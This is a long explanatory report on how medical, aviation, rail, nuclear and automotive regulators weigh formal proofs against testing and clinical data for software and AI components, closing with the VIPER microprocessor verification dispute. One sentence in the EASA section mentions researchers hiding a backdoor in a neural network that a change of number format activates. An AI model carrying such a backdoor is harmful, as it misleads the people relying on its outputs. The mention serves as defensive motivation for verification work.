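A 510(k) application compares a new device with a predicate, a device already legally on the market, so the manufacturer doesn't need a proof if the predicate reached the market without one. A proof could still help if the new device works differently. For example, a pump maker that replaced a fixed dosing formula with a trained model could use a proven cap on single doses to argue that the change doesn't allow larger ones. It would need other evidence that the model chooses suitable doses below the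 cap.

#### The data behind a typical clearance

Most AI devices analyze medical images. The manufacturer typically runs the software on stored scans with known diagnoses and counts the mistakes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries for 691 devices. Only 323 summaries gave a sample size, and the median was 300. Of the 305 that stated how the data were collected, 252 listed only retrospective data. Six devices had been tested in a randomized trial.

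Suppose 150 of 300 stored scans show bleeding in the brain, and the software detects 138 of those 150. Its measured sensitivity is 92%, and the true figure is probably between about 87% and 95%. This is useful evidence about the software, but it doesn't show whether doctors who use the software treat patients sooner or whether more patients survive.

### How few devices have had trials

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) published the newest count in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They searched for trials and publications linked to every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025.

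| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered clinical trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial of patient outcomes, such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

Thirty of the 34 trials were prospective, meaning researchers followed patients forward instead of using old records. In 28 of the 34, the main result was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older patients.

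These figures understate how much testing took place, because Abulibdeh and colleagues searched public records and trial registries, and so missed studies that companies kept private or never registered. They found trials for only three of 1,059 radiology devices. The earlier radiology review used the FDA's own summaries and found reported prospective testing for 33 of 717 devices, or 5%.

Some devices reach the market without any clinical test. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found no reported clinical test for 22.8% of devices, which were cleared based on their similarity to a predicate device.

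These clearances are hard to reconcile with Geerlings's statement that a proof is the only way to satisfy regulators. The FDA has let more than a thousand AI devices onto the market, mostly by comparing them with older ones. But the evidence it accepted is limited. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis in which 6% of 950 devices had recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. Formal proof could prevent some software faults, but it wouldn't supply the missing data on patients.

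### Updating a model after clearance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This burdens AI developers, who may want to retrain a model several times a year. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews planned changes in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new submission each time.

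The FDA finalized guidance on these plans in December 2024, replacing a draft from 2023, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. It issued another final version in August 2025. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain, that version covers all three routes to market. A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, such as retraining a carbohydrate estimator on photographs of more kinds of food.
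2. The modification protocol specifies the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results that an update must achieve. It also covers how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks.

For each update, the manufacturer runs the agreed tests, records the results in its quality system and revises the labeling where necessary. It can't use the plan to release an update that fails the tests or goes beyond the listed changes.

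#### When an update invalidates a proof

The two-input pump alarm sounds when the score m = h1 − h2 − 1 is above zero. A verifier proved that it always sounds when x1 is between 2 and 4 and x2 is between 1 and 3. If the manufacturer retrains the network to reduce false alarms, the constant subtracted in the score might change from 1 to 2.5. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, h1 is 4 and h2 is 2, so the score would be −0.5 and the alarm would stay silent.

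The new network could still do better on the manufacturer's test data if such readings are rare. The manufacturer should therefore include the verifier in the modification protocol and release an update only if the proof succeeds again. Repeating the proof might take seconds for a small network.

Retraining the carbohydrate estimator leaves the proof of the dose cap valid, unless the new model can send the cap a value the proof doesn't cover, such as "not a number".

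Clinical evidence has the same problem with updates, and clinical studies take much longer to repeat. Under Section 860.7, the device tested in a well-controlled investigation must be standardized in design and performance. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that the version tested in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends.

#### The unfinished lifecycle guidance

The FDA has also drafted broader advice on AI devices, from design to monitoring after sale. The 67-page draft covers risks, data, user interfaces and what to include in a submission (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It had not been finalized as of May 2026 (Chen, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*). The FDA put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for lower-priority documents. Manufacturers can use the draft to see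 what reviewers are likely to ask, but it isn't binding.

### Formal methods for infusion pumps

The FDA has shown its most visible interest in formal methods in its work on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or fluids into the body. Manufacturers recalled these pumps 87 times from 2005 through 2009. In describing its pump software research, the FDA says that a modern pump may contain more than 100,000 lines of code, and that nobody can test such software comprehensively as part of a complete system.

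FDA engineers therefore worked with universities on a different process, in which developers build a mathematical model of the software, check its safety properties, and then show that the code follows the model. The FDA's laboratory also studied static analysis, in which a program examines source code, without running it, to find bugs or prove that certain errors can't occur.

The best-known result is the Generic Infusion Pump project, a collaboration with the University of Pennsylvania and a Fraunhofer research center in Maryland. It produced models and safety requirements that manufacturers could adapt, along with a sample hazard analysis for a pain-relief pump. Researchers verified a model of such a pump against the requirements, generated code from the model and ran the code on a real pump. They had to add code to connect the generated code to the hardware, so they also tested whether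 the finished software behaved like the model.

The FDA supported this work as research and didn't treat the model as approved. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)* does not claim that its material is complete or correct. Any company that uses it in a regulated product must still verify and validate that product.

#### A place for proofs in a safety case

In guidance finalized in 2014, the FDA recommended that manufacturers of infusion pumps include a safety case in their 510(k) submissions. A safety case starts with a claim about the whole device, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For an insulin pump, part of it might look like this:

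| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| No single dose exceeds the maximum | Formal proof and tests of the installed software |
| The maximum is suitable for the patient | Clinical data and medical review |
| The pump detects a blocked tube | Laboratory tests |
| Patients can enter their meals correctly | Trials with users |

This way, a proof only has to support a specific claim, not the whole claim of safety, and a reviewer can spot missing claims, such as a limit on doses per hour.

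### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets some AI systems prescribe under supervision that loosens as they build a track record. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the profession can jointly suspend state rules for a limited trial.

| Company and task | A doctor approves before issue | A doctor reviews afterward | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic: refills for chronic conditions | First 250 patients in the original plan | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of refills each month |
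| Legion Health: psychiatric refills | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly samples |
| Nolla Health: new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | 500 patients in the second stage | Weekly samples |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages of Nolla's pilot. Nolla's system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and its pilot runs until October 5, 2027.

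Doctronic's pilot began in October 2025, and Utah has since tightened its first stage. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors now have to approve 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can advance to the next stage. Under the original terms, a drug that doctors had checked only twice could have advanced after 250 refills, most of them for blood pressure drugs.

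#### How much the early stages can show

Legion's AI has to agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. It can therefore advance with up to four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. With that many disagreements, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 3.6% based on the first stage and 1.6% based on the second, if future cases resemble the tested ones.

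A doctor and the AI can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that the AI is right. Doctors also disagree among themselves. In early slides, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. The state had also begun an independent evaluation, which critics had called for. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that found limited evidence from before Doctronic's launch.

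A proof could help with the "hard stops", the rules that block a prescription, by showing that the code never issues one when the patient's record meets a blocking condition. Nolla's system must not treat anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. Utah requires at least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed hard stops before a pilot like this can advance. But if only ten early applicants should be blocked and the system blocks all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

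The proof wouldn't help if a patient didn't know she was pregnant, or if the AI gave severe acne a score of 3. Doctors have to look at patients or their photographs to catch those errors. Utah also requires companies to report severe adverse events within 24 hours and return to full review by doctors, which is a safeguard if the early results turn out to be misleading.

#### What Utah's permission doesn't settle

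Not all doctors have accepted this approach. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. Officials refused because a doctor was still approving every refill, and they invited the board to review the data (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

Utah can waive only its own rules, and it states that an agreement isn't an endorsement. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether its software is a medical device that needs FDA review. In July, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signaled it didn't plan to intervene in Utah's refill program, but that doesn't mean the FDA has found the software safe and effective.

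### Clinical evaluation in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation for every device. The manufacturer gathers clinical data, judges whether they support its claims and updates the evaluation throughout the device's life. The data can come from a study of the device, published research or experience with the device after it goes on sale. A manufacturer can also use data from an equivalent device, but only if it shows that the two are technically, biologically and clinically similar.

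EU guidance from 2020 divides the clinical evaluation of software into three parts. For a tool that estimates carbohydrate from a photograph of a meal, they would be:

- Valid clinical association: the amount of carbohydrate in a meal affects how much insulin the patient needs. Published research can show this.
- Technical performance: the tool turns photographs into accurate estimates. A proof can support claims about the code, but the accuracy of the trained model has to come from tests.
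- Clinical performance: patients who use the estimates get the intended benefit. This needs clinical data.

Article 61(10) of the regulation allows a manufacturer to rely on nonclinical testing alone if clinical data wouldn't be appropriate. The manufacturer must justify this based on its risk analysis, how the device interacts with the body, the intended clinical performance and the manufacturer's claims. A proof could be part of such a case for a simple, low-risk device.

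An automatic insulin pump would have little chance of qualifying for this exception. The regulation puts pumps that measure glucose and adjust the treatment themselves in class III, its highest risk class, which normally requires a clinical investigation. A proof of the dose cap would go into the technical documentation that the notified body examines, alongside the patient results.

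## What regulators accept in aviation, rail, nuclear power and driving

Financial and medical regulators treat a proof as one more piece of evidence. Aviation regulators go further and let a proof replace certain tests. Rail and nuclear engineers have also relied on proofs for decades. In all three industries, the accepted proofs were about programs that people wrote from exact requirements, and this approach has been much harder to apply to trained models.

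### How a proof can replace tests of aircraft software

Most software on airliners follows DO-178C, a standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept. It has five levels based on the worst result of a failure, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it wouldn't affect safety. A developer has to meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D.

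Many of the objectives concern testing. The developer tests the program against each requirement, then measures how much of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test reached may have no requirement behind it, so the developer must explain why it is there. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the landing gear retracts only when the aircraft is airborne and the lever is up, that takes three tests, one with both conditions true and one with each condition false in turn.

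DO-333, a supplement from 2011, lets a developer use formal analysis for some of these objectives. A proof can replace tests of individual functions and some manual reviews of requirements, designs and code. To get this certification credit, the developer has to meet several conditions:

- The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning.
- The method must be sound, so that it never reports a property as true when it is false. A product with a measured soundness of 99.4%, such as AWS's system for checking answers against a policy, would not qualify as a whole, though its solver might.
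- The developer must state and justify every assumption. While the guidance was still in preparation, the PHM Society (2010), an engineering association, listed "false hypotheses" among the common errors it should prevent.
- If the proof also replaces the measurement of code coverage, the developer must show that the requirements are complete, that the analysis covers each one fully, and that the program contains no unintended data flows or code without a purpose.

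The proof tool usually needs approval too, because a fault in it could hide a fault in the aircraft. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the evidence needed for that approval. It requires more evidence when the developer of highly critical software uses the tool's result to skip other checks.

Even with a proof, some testing is always required. A proof about source code counts for the compiled program only if the developer shows that the compiler preserved the proved property. The developer also has to run the software on the aircraft's own type of computer to check things such as timing, memory use and communication with other equipment. Researchers who tested verified distributed systems found most of the remaining bugs where the proved code interacted with the network, the disk and the operating system.

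Airbus was using proofs before DO-333 existed. It replaced tests of individual functions with proofs for some of the most critical software on the A380. In 2003 an analysis tool called Astrée took under an hour and a half to prove that errors such as division by zero could not occur in 132,000 lines of flight control code for the Airbus A340. Engineers still had to use simulators and test flights to establish that the aircraft handled well, because the proof didn't cover handling.

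### A driverless metro line

European rail software followed the EN 50128 standard until EN 50716 replaced it in 2023. For the two highest safety levels, EN 50128 "highly recommended" formal methods, so a developer who left them out had to justify the alternative.

The best-known example is Line 14 of the Paris Metro, which opened in 1998 with no drivers. The French company Matra Transport wrote the line's safety software with the B method. Engineers start with an abstract description of what the software must do and add detail in stages until they reach something close to code. At each stage, a tool generates statements that must be true for the new version to remain faithful to the previous one, and the engineers must prove them all.

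Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the B method, later published figures for the project. The team wrote 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of code in the programming language Ada. Software automatically proved about 92% of the 27,800 statements that needed proof, and people spent roughly seven person-months guiding the proofs of the other 2,250.

In return, Matra skipped the tests of individual functions. Tests of the complete system found no bugs in the proved software, and in 2007, after nine years of service, the line was still running version 1.0. But the proof depended on a correct description of the track, including the positions of platforms and switches, and engineers had to check that data separately.

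### The Darlington shutdown computers

The Canadian case went less smoothly. In the late 1980s, the utility Ontario Hydro was finishing the Darlington nuclear station, which relied on computers to decide when to shut down a reactor. Canada's nuclear regulator would not license the software based on the usual reviews and tests. It asked for a mathematical comparison of the code with the software's requirements, on the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas.

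One team wrote tables that gave the correct output for every combination of conditions. A second team worked out similar tables from the code alone. A third then had to show that the two sets matched, and a fourth audited the work. People did these proofs by hand, so this was not machine-checked formal verification. The regulator also wanted a hazard analysis and tests with random inputs.

The work delayed the license, which was expensive for a utility with a finished reactor. The regulator eventually accepted the software but required a redesign because it considered the code too difficult to maintain. For the new version, engineers wrote the requirements as tables from the start and used software tools to check part of the work. The original team had written the code first and the mathematics afterward, which costs more than starting with the mathematics.

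A shutdown system suits this treatment because its job is easy to describe briefly. It has to act when a measurement such as reactor power or coolant pressure crosses a limit. Engineers can list every such condition and argue about each one.

### Why the software rules don't fit a trained network

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain where this approach fails. All three work for aerospace companies that want to use machine learning. DO-178C assumes that engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can do that for a single weight in a neural network. Measuring code coverage doesn't help either, because every input runs through all the neurons, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

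The same is true of the insulin pump's two-input alarm network. Running it on one reading executes all three lines of its arithmetic but gives almost no evidence of how the alarm responds to other readings.

Developers also normally train a network on powerful computers, then convert it to run on a much smaller computer in the aircraft. The conversion can slightly change the network's outputs.

### Learning assurance at EASA

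EASA's answer is "learning assurance". It asks the developer for enough evidence to be confident that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the network performs well enough on new data. The work has four main stages:

1. The developer defines the operating conditions, such as the altitudes, weather and sensor readings in which the network has to work.
2. The developer collects data and shows that it covers those conditions.
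3. The developer trains the network, then checks its accuracy, its response to small disturbances and its behavior in unusual conditions.
4. The developer converts the network for the aircraft's computer and checks it again there.

Formal methods have a definite role in the last stage. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA says that the developer should list the network's important properties and verify that the conversion preserved them. It expects this to require specific methods, such as formal methods. The concern is realistic, because Szász and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network and a change of number format was enough to activate it.

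The developer still has to measure accuracy on test data and try difficult cases such as snow or fog. The finished component also has to pass tests against its requirements, first on the target computer and then together with the sensors. EASA adds that graphics processors will need their own guidance, because existing hardware rules don't cover some of their features, such as unpredictable timing.

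According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept machine learning only in components below Levels A and B, and only if the network learns from labeled examples before the aircraft flies. A company can't justify a lower level by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system. These limits apply even if the company has a proof about the network.

#### The rules in preparation

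The EU AI Act leaves the detailed requirements for aircraft to aviation law, so EASA is writing them. On November 10, 2025, it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that safety-related systems may not keep learning while in service. Developers would have to do any retraining offline, introduce each update through a documented process, and monitor performance in operation.

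Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general standards to separate fields. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists the regulations it may amend, including those on airworthiness, drones and air traffic control.

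In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI and advanced automation. With advanced automation, the human may supervise from a distance or not be present at all. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work.

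In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) summarizes the evidence it wants: requirements, verification and validation, robustness testing, performance monitoring, software version control and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment. A proof could support several of these, but EASA does not list proof separately in the summary.

According to the same paper, an AI tool that engineers use on the ground may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By that logic, a company could let a language model search for proofs without qualifying the model, as long as a trusted checker examines every result. The company would still have to review any specification that the model wrote.

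### The FAA's first neural network

The FAA is learning from individual projects before it writes general rules. When a company proposes something new, the company and the FAA can agree on the necessary evidence in a document called an issue paper.

Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, used this route for a function that recommends the best cruising altitude to pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The FAA and Collins treated the function as Level D software because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins described the network, the conditions for its use, the training data and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how the network can comply with existing rules.

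Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that machine learning can get through the existing process. Cofer works for Collins, and the case is an easy one, since a poor recommendation mainly wastes fuel. Still, the case shows that the FAA didn't insist on a formal proof for a function with little effect on safety. Cofer (2023) makes a similar point about Level D in general in his slides, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The developer treats the software as a closed box and tests whether it meets its requirements, with very little attention to how it works inside.

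For later projects, the FAA wants requirements and evidence on six characteristics of the finished model:

- how closely its output matches the expected output
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended operating conditions
- its expected error
- the statistical confidence in its results
- how much its output changes when an input changes
- whether the data covers all valid inputs

A neural network verifier can give a proven answer on the fifth of these and on some aspects of the second. The expected error and the statistical confidence have to come from data.

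#### A joint standard that stops at Level C

The two regulators would avoid duplicate work if they accepted a single standard, as they do with DO-178C. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, has been writing one under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the first edition was due in mid-2026 and would cover only Levels C and D. The committee, which includes regulators, had not agreed how to handle Levels A and B.

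EASA worried that the draft would arrive too late for EASA's own rules. The FAA objected to the draft's emphasis on the development process and wanted more attention to the finished model. A proof about the finished network would suit the FAA's approach well because it concerns what the network computes, regardless of how the company trained it.

### The bearing study

In their joint study ForMuLA, EASA and Collins tested how formal methods could support learning assurance, using a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* explains that maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so a wrong number doesn't directly affect a flight.

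Collins engineers described the mathematics in a separate paper, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. They verified two main properties. Stability means that a small disturbance in the sensor data changes the estimate only slightly. If x is a set of readings and L(x) the estimated life, then:

for all x' close to x, |L(x') − L(x)| ≤ ε

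Monotonicity means the estimate moves in the right direction. For example, if signs of wear build up faster over a period, the network shouldn't predict a longer life.

Suppose ε is 10 hours and the network estimates that a bearing will last 300 hours. A proof of stability guarantees an estimate between 290 and 310 hours for every nearby set of readings. The proof is still valid if the bearing will fail after 100 hours. Engineers can find that error only by comparing estimates with how long worn-out bearings actually lasted.

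Kirov and colleagues wanted these properties to hold everywhere but could not prove that directly, so they proved them around points in the test data. They left to future work how much could go wrong in the gaps between those points. To save time, they combined a technique that computes safe bounds on the output with one that searches for counterexamples by simulation.

Collins has also supplied networks of this kind to the annual verification competition. In these problems, according to Kaulen and colleagues, between two and 16 inputs change at once, by 5% to 40%. That range is more useful than the hundredth of a millimeter of camera movement in the competition's robot problems.

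The study connected its results to EASA's objectives on stability, robustness, intended behavior and data quality. But it was a research project, and EASA didn't approve the estimator as a result. The report recommends no particular tool and says the methods need further development before they can handle larger networks.

### What MLEAP found about guarantees

EASA then managed a larger project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting the agency's objectives. The French testing laboratory LNE, the verification company Numalis and an Airbus subsidiary spent two years on it. They worked with a speech recognizer for air traffic control, a system that spots damage on aircraft, and a version of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system.

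#### Performance on new data

EASA wants developers to put a limit on the difference between a network's error rate on its training data and its error rate in use. Mathematicians have proved many such limits. In a simple textbook version, n is the number of training examples, b is the number of bits needed to store the network's weights, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong:

difference ≤ √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

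With 10,000 training examples and a δ of 5%, the difference is at most about 12 percentage points for a tiny network with 50 weights of 8 bits each (b = 400). For a network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each (b = 320,000), the formula gives a limit of 333 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tried more refined limits in *MLEAP* and ran into similar trouble. They report that the limits were precise for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep ones. They also warn that some popular measures indicate that a network will do better on new data when it will do worse.

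A separate test set avoids the problem of size. If the developer finishes the network before testing it, the term with b disappears, and 10,000 test cases limit the difference between the measured and true error rates to about 1.2 percentage points. That is still much too coarse for failures that should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The limit also assumes that the test data represents real flights. MLEAP found no tool that could measure this directly, so experts had to judge it from several partial indicators.

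Even a well-measured error rate may not show whether a system is safe. The damage detector's target was 95% accuracy, but Galibert and colleagues point out that a developer also needs to know how the remaining 5%, the errors, are distributed. Missing 5% of all small dents is a different problem from missing most of the lightning damage.

#### Robustness

The project was more positive about using proof to assess robustness. It rated formal methods as suitable for showing that a network is stable, that it reacts to the right parts of an input, and that a system can't reach a forbidden state. It considered statistical tests better for measuring bias and variance. The third category of methods, which includes field trials and expert review, gave less confidence and might be enough only for systems with little effect on safety.

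Most robustness properties that tools can prove are local, as in ForMuLA. Galibert and colleagues therefore recommend combining proofs around selected points with statistical sampling across the rest. The advice is sensible, though Numalis had an interest in the question. It sells a formal verification tool for neural networks and edits the ISO/IEC 24029 standards on the same subject.

### Safety cases for self-driving cars

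Self-driving software has no equivalent of DO-333. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a self-driving system before it goes on the road. Some states, including California, require permits.

Under UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, a company has to write a safety case, which is an argument that its system is safe, and have it independently assessed. The standard lists many hazards and mistakes that the case should address, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a technology. The company also has to choose measurements that would reveal errors in its argument once its cars are in service.

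ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Earlier standards dealt with faults in a car's electronics and with systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 adds problems with training data and learned behavior, and calls for an argument, backed by evidence, that the AI component is safe enough for its role in the car.

A proof can support one claim in such a case. Suppose a car travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a. It needs this distance to stop:

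d = v × t + v² / 2a

A car traveling at 20 meters per second (about 45 mph) needs 43.3 meters to stop if it takes half a second to react (10 meters) and then brakes at 6 meters per second squared (33.3 meters). A developer could prove that the software always brakes in time if the sensors report a stationary obstacle at least that far away and the brakes perform as specified. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, has published a safety model that uses more elaborate formulas of this sort.

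If the cameras recognize the obstacle only at 30 meters, the car hits it at about 28 mph, even though the braking software has done exactly what the proof requires. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence from driving and simulation on how early the car recognizes obstacles, in what weather and with what exceptions.

### Waymo's average and California's freeway ban

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has the longest record of driverless driving. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers.

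Waymo's comparison with human drivers relies partly on estimates. In its published studies, Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency. For human drivers, it uses police records and traffic volumes from the areas where it operates. It adjusts the human figures for the kinds of roads its cars use and for minor crashes that people never report to the police. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them. The result depends on those adjustments, and Waymo made the comparison itself, but small errors in the benchmark could not explain a difference of 82%.

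Even so, on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

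The ban is consistent with the average. A car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anything doesn't add to the count of injury crashes, even though it could have hit workers. An average can also hide a weakness on one type of road. Suppose human drivers covering the same miles would have had 1,000 injury crashes, 950 on city streets and 50 on freeways. An 82% reduction leaves 180. If the driverless cars had 130 of those on city streets and 50 on freeways, they would be no safer than human drivers on freeways, and the company could still report the 82% reduction.

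California left the cars on the roads where their record was good and removed them from those where they had behaved dangerously, much as an aviation regulator limits an aircraft's operating conditions. A proof about the driving software would have helped only if it covered the situations in which the cars behaved dangerously. A developer can prove that a car never enters a lane marked as closed on its internal map, but the software must first recognize that a row of cones or a line of police cars means the lane is closed.

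### Small functions and perception

Cofer sorts aviation uses of machine learning by complexity and by how much harm a failure could do. He is more optimistic than EASA about the simple ones. If a network takes only a few sensor values, each with a known minimum and maximum, he thinks developers might be able to show the absence of unintended behavior, even at Level A, through formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing.

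Networks of this kind often replace an existing formula or table to save memory or computing time. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, imitate tables of collision-avoidance advice. A proof needs a correct answer for every input, and the tables supply it. The cruise-altitude function is similar, since the older algorithm can show what the network should have recommended.

Verification can find real faults in such networks. Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away when another aircraft less than 2,750 meters away is flying in the same direction. It also found that the aircraft didn't turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. An engineer could recognize this as a fault at once because the requirement was clear.

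A camera system for landing has no such table. Its input is an image with perhaps a million numbers, and the requirement is to find the runway. Cofer calls perception a strong point of neural networks and the hardest thing to verify, because the networks are large and their requirements are hard to write. He doesn't expect complex networks to meet the objectives for the most critical functions yet.

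One way around this is to let a complicated network make suggestions and have a simpler system supervise it. Collins demonstrated the idea with two aircraft. A neural network planned a route around the other aircraft, while separate software predicted where the route would lead and switched to a conventional backup planner if it predicted danger. The supervisor and the backup are easier to specify and verify than the network.

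The supervisor in that demonstration received the other aircraft's position by radio. Pedestrians don't broadcast their positions, so a supervisor in a car has to detect them with cameras and other sensors. Developers can add a second set of sensors with different weaknesses, but they then have to show by testing how often both sets miss the same person.

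## Disputes over products sold as proven correct

Aviation regulators decide what a proof has to cover before they let it replace a test. A company that buys a product advertised as proven usually hasn't agreed with the seller on what the proof must cover, so they disagree about it later. Such disputes arose over a microprocessor in the 1980s, a set of driving rules in 2017 and a cryptographic library in 2026. Only the driving rules concern AI. They are ordinary formulas, but they are meant to keep self-driving cars safe, and those cars use AI to see the road.

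### The VIPER microprocessor

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor for systems whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. The designers called it VIPER, for "verifiable integrated processor for enhanced reliability", and kept it simple enough to analyze mathematically.

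In 1987, two of the VIPER microprocessor's developers wrote that they had used formal methods to prove that its gate-level design, the detailed plan of the chip's logic circuits, conformed to its specification. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) also quotes a 1988 text that advertised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the technical press reported that mathematics had ruled out design faults.

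#### Three links in a chain

The designers described VIPER at four levels. The top level defined what each instruction should do, and the major-state level broke each instruction into steps. The block level showed the main components, and the gate level showed the circuits. A complete proof would have had to connect all four.

| Link | Evidence in 1989 | Brock and Hunt's assessment |
|---|---|---|
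| Top level to major-state level | Machine-checked proof with more than a million steps | Formal proof |
| Top level to block level | Partial machine-checked proof with more than 7 million steps | Incomplete |
| Block level to gate level | Simulation and case-by-case checks | Informal |

Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge did the first two proofs under a contract from RSRE. John Cullyer, who led the design team, had outlined the first by hand in three weeks, and the machine-checked version took six person-months. The proof in *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* (Cohn, 1988) had to cover 24 possible sequences of steps. Cohn found minor errors in both descriptions, but they apparently weren't in the chips.

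#### The objections

Cohn then became one of the first critics of the way others described her work. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, she explains that the first proof doesn't establish much by itself. Both descriptions contain the same expression for VIPER's arithmetic unit, so the proof didn't show whether the chip adds correctly. The top level also leaves out what happens when an operator resets the chip or the memory fails to respond, so no proof against it could cover those events. Cohn wanted people to name the level at which they had verified a device rather than just call it "verified".

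She also knew how easily errors can enter a description. The designers had supplied part of the block level as a diagram, and she swapped two line names when translating it into logic. She derived plausible results from the faulty version and noticed the mistake only later, while looking through it unsystematically.

In a review for NASA, Brock and Hunt examined the proofs and concluded that there was not enough evidence for the claim about the gate-level design. The designers had switched to another language between the block and gate levels without proving the translation correct. They also hadn't proved that their simulation covered every case. The top level was also incomplete. It defined addition only on strings of bits and never connected the result to signed numbers, so a programmer couldn't use it to prove that a program adds −3 and 5 correctly.

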